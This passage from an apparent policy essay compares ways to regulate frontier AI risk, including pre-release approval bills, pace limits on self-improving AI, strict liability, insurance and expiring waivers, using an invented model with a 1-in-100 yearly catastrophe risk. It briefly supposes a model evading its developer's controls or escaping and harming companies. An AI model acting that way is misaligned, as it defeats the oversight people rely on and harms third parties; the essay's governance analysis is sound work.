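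More than a year later, *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five developers' frameworks with international risk management standards. The frameworks often did not explain why the company had chosen a capability threshold or how test results related to the severity and likelihood of harm, although this reasoning was supposed to produce the thresholds.

When risk estimates are poor, a regulator has good reason not to approve a model whose estimated risk falls just below the limit, but little reason to ignore an estimate far above it. The regulator could therefore forbid release when the estimate exceeds the limit, but require more than a low estimate to permit it. Under a limit like Buhl and colleagues' illustrative one, the developer in the test case would have to stop even if its estimate were a thousand times too high.

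Such a rule has to specify which number counts. If the developer's staff gave equal weight to estimates of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, the average would be 3.7%, nearly four times their middle figure. The rule would also reward a developer for making no estimate, as Illinois's proposed liability shield would. The rule can work only if somebody who gains nothing from the release makes or repeats the estimate.

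A law can also set a limit that is almost impossible to exceed. The federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable and "imminent" risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The accident in the test case would kill 20,000 times as many people as the bill's threshold of 50. But a 1 in 100 chance spread over a year is hardly imminent, so the government would probably be unable to block the model.

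### Permission before release

A legislator can instead make the developer bear the uncertainty by requiring it to satisfy an outside body before it proceeds. Doubt then counts against the release, as it did under Kalkar. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which takes this approach, on 3 December 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Three members of the House had published an outline of their own bill, the SAFE AI Act, two weeks earlier and have since released a discussion draft. The table follows the comparison in Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

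| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators placed inside the company |
| What it covers | Release | Release and use inside the company |
| What stops a model | The developer needs approval to release it | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
| Limits on the growth of capabilities | No | The regulator could impose them |

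Both bills would probably stop the developer in the test case if the people deciding learned of its estimate. An official who had read that 10,000 deaths a year were expected could hardly approve the model. Evaluators working inside the company would be more likely to learn of the estimate, and they could object before the company used the model for its own research. Schiff had praised the idea of truly independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), but his bill leaves the testing to outside organisations.

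The SAFE AI Act would also let the government act faster through emergency orders. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes these as orders against models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The danger in the test case is certainly serious, but a company's lawyers would dispute whether it is immediate. The ordinary power to block a release would avoid this dispute, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months.

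A rule that requires proof still leaves the outside body to decide what counts as proof. If that body demanded as much as the Kalkar court did, no advanced model could pass, so officials would be tempted to turn the duty into one of effort themselves, by accepting a record of good testing. The public would still gain something, because the developer would no longer decide how much evidence was enough.

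A regulator also needs people who can understand the evidence. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), a commentary on one blueprint for checks before release, argues that a requirement for such checks binds only as far as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, can enforce it. The blueprint relied on private assessors, whom someone would have to train and organise from scratch. The institute suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. That favours the SAFE AI Act's evaluators over MONITOR's verification organisations.

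Neither bill is law. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any AI bill must survive a veto by a president who favours light regulation. Democrats will control both houses from January, but overriding a veto takes two thirds of each, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor so far.

Even without a safety law, the government has already stopped frontier models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it allowed them back on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats this and the delayed general release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as signs of a licensing system in practice. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in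 effect formalise this system.

The episode shows that the United States can halt a commercial model within days if officials want to. It also explains Hashim's complaint that Anthropic's draft could make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now, because the draft would require an imminent danger. But export controls exist to keep technology from foreign users and contain no test of how safe a model must be. A developer therefore cannot know in advance what evidence would satisfy the department, and the public cannot judge whether it lifted the order for good reasons.

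### Limits on pace

The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or how much they put into developing them. CAISI could require a set level of human oversight too, and Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

Some in the industry sympathize with this aim. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. In response to the statement, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track the trend but not to limit it, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Amodei's legal "speed limit" on self-improving AI would go further. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version internally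 (Parekh 2026, in *AI*).

Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, questions whether lawmakers can define the AI self-improvement they want to slow. It is unclear, for example, which of these would count: using a coding agent to improve training software, or letting the agent run experiments and pick the best results. Lorica admits being sceptical of new regulation, but the difficulty is real. Limiting inputs, such as the computing power used for training, would avoid some of it because regulators can measure inputs. However, better algorithms could still raise capabilities without more computing power.

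A pace limit would give safeguards time to catch up before the next model, but it would not forbid a model that already exists. In the previous section's invented example, new capabilities raised the risk by 50% a year while better practice removed 20%, so the risk kept growing. If a pace limit halved the yearly increase to 25%, the risk would stay constant, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The test-case developer would have to apply the limit before training the dangerous model, since afterwards that model's risk would stay at 1 in 100.

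### A benchmark that the companies do not set

The EU Code lets developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk. On 16 September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute urged the Senate not to copy this. In its letter (ARI, 2026), the coalition asked for a law under which the government sets binding standards and independent auditors check compliance. It also asked Congress to leave states free to go further. The SAFE AI Act would meet much of this request.

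Such a benchmark rises over time if it refers to the best methods known at each date and companies must apply new methods to models they have already released. The regulator would decide which methods count, as HSE does for good practice, so developers' own habits would not set the standard.

Standards bodies may be too slow for this work. Ziosi and colleagues note that the International Organization for Standardization reviews its standards every five years, and that the International Electrotechnical Commission can take three to twelve. Suppose a safeguard that halved the test-case risk appeared just after a review. It would prevent 5,000 expected deaths a year, so waiting five years to require it would mean 25,000 more expected deaths.

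Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, which promotes private verification of AI, argues that perfect rules frozen in place "won't work". In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he supports the FRONTIER Act because it would create a competitive market of independent verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. According to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, licensed verifiers under the bipartisan version of the bill would have monitored the most powerful models continuously and reported to CAISI at least twice a year. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could have asked a court to block it.

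That version would therefore have kept a limit, but only if a verifier recognised the danger and a prosecutor acted on it. The same piece concedes that adequate tests do not exist yet, and that nobody can say how much testing is enough to call a system safe. Competition between verifiers could also reward the most lenient, as it seems to have done among Gujarat's auditors before the reform. Since the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, the verifiers would have more influence over what counts as safe.

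The test-case developer already uses every known safeguard, so a benchmark limited to available methods would not delay the model's release. If someone later invented a better safeguard, the developer would have to adopt it or withdraw the model. The benchmark would forbid the release itself only if it included precautions that nobody can yet build, as under Kalkar.

### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

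Governments can also discourage dangerous models by making them unprofitable. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticised Illinois's proposed liability shield, argues for this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He proposes that courts treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, as they already do blasting with explosives, which would make developers strictly liable for the harm their models cause.

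Weil saw that this would not work for a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for, so he proposed adding punitive damages to smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. Suppose the model in the test case also has a 1 in 5 yearly chance of a lesser accident, such as an escape that harms a few companies. The expected loss from the catastrophe is £20 billion a year. If courts added £100 billion to the damages for each lesser accident, the developer would pay an extra £20 billion a year on average, which equals that expected loss. A company worth £500 billion could pay the £100 billion, but not the £2 trillion for the catastrophe itself.

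The developer could still release the model if it expected to earn more than that. Strict liability puts a price on residual risk but sets no upper limit on it. The price is also only as accurate as the risk estimate behind it. If a court put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, the punitive damages would fall to £10 billion, and if the catastrophe came before any lesser accident, the developer would never pay them.

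Critics of strict liability argue that it could stop models that do more good than harm, because developers would pay for all the harm their models cause but do not collect most of the benefits to other people. A negligence rule avoids this problem by making only careless developers liable. The objection is reasonable for ordinary harms from a useful product, but much weaker for a model with an expected death toll of 10,000 a year.

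The SAFE AI Act would impose a form of strict liability by holding developers responsible for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This would cover a repeat of the Hugging Face attack, but not a terrorist's deliberate misuse of a model. The blueprint that the Institute for Security and Technology examined would keep liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption for companies that comply. The institute thinks this liability would give the other duties consequences, but the blueprint states it as a single principle and does not say how courts should apply it.

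Weil also wanted developers to carry insurance. If the law required it, a developer that no insurer would cover could not go ahead. The effect depends on how much cover the law requires. A policy that paid out £50 billion after the test-case accident would cost about £500 million a year at a fair price. A large developer could afford that premium, but it is only a fortieth of the expected harm. Requiring cover for the full £2 trillion would amount to a ban, because no insurer could pay such a claim. A legislature that chose the amount would therefore be setting an implicit upper limit on risk.

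### Waivers that expire

A government may eventually want a model that fails the government's own safety rule, perhaps because a rival country has such a model. Officials can reinterpret the rule until the model passes, but then the official record will show that the developer complied. If they instead leave the rule unchanged, waive it for a fixed period and publicly explain why, the record will show that the model fell short.

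American vehicle law allows waivers of this kind. In 2020 the federal road safety regulator exempted Nuro, a maker of driverless delivery vehicles, from rules that made little sense without a driver, such as the one requiring mirrors. The exemption lasted two years and covered at most 2,500 vehicles a year. The regulator had to publish its decision and reasons, and each vehicle had to carry a label naming the standards it did not meet.

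No legislator seems to have proposed an equivalent for frontier AI. The footnote in Anthropic's old policy came closest, because it required the company to acknowledge the overall danger if it lowered its safeguards to match a rival's. But Anthropic would have granted the exception to itself, and the exception had no end date. A statute could require the developer to publish its risk estimate and its plan for meeting the rule, and require an outside official to sign the waiver. When the waiver expired, the developer would have to withdraw the model unless it could meet the rule or justify a new waiver.

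The test-case developer would have to state in its application that the model was expected to kill 10,000 people a year on average. A minister might approve it during a war, but probably not to help one company's sales. The risk would also grow with each renewal. After five one-year waivers, the chance that the accident had happened would be 4.9% (1 − 0.99⁵).

Temporary exceptions tend to become permanent. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which caps the nuclear industry's liability, as a ten-year measure in 1957, and in 2024 it extended the act to 2065. Officials who have signed one waiver may also find it awkward to refuse the next, since refusing would suggest that the first was a mistake. The law could limit the number of renewals, or require a different official to sign each one and the developer to show that the risk had fallen since the last. Downloaded copies of a model would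 remain in use after a waiver expired, so a government could sensibly grant waivers only for models that developers keep on their own servers.
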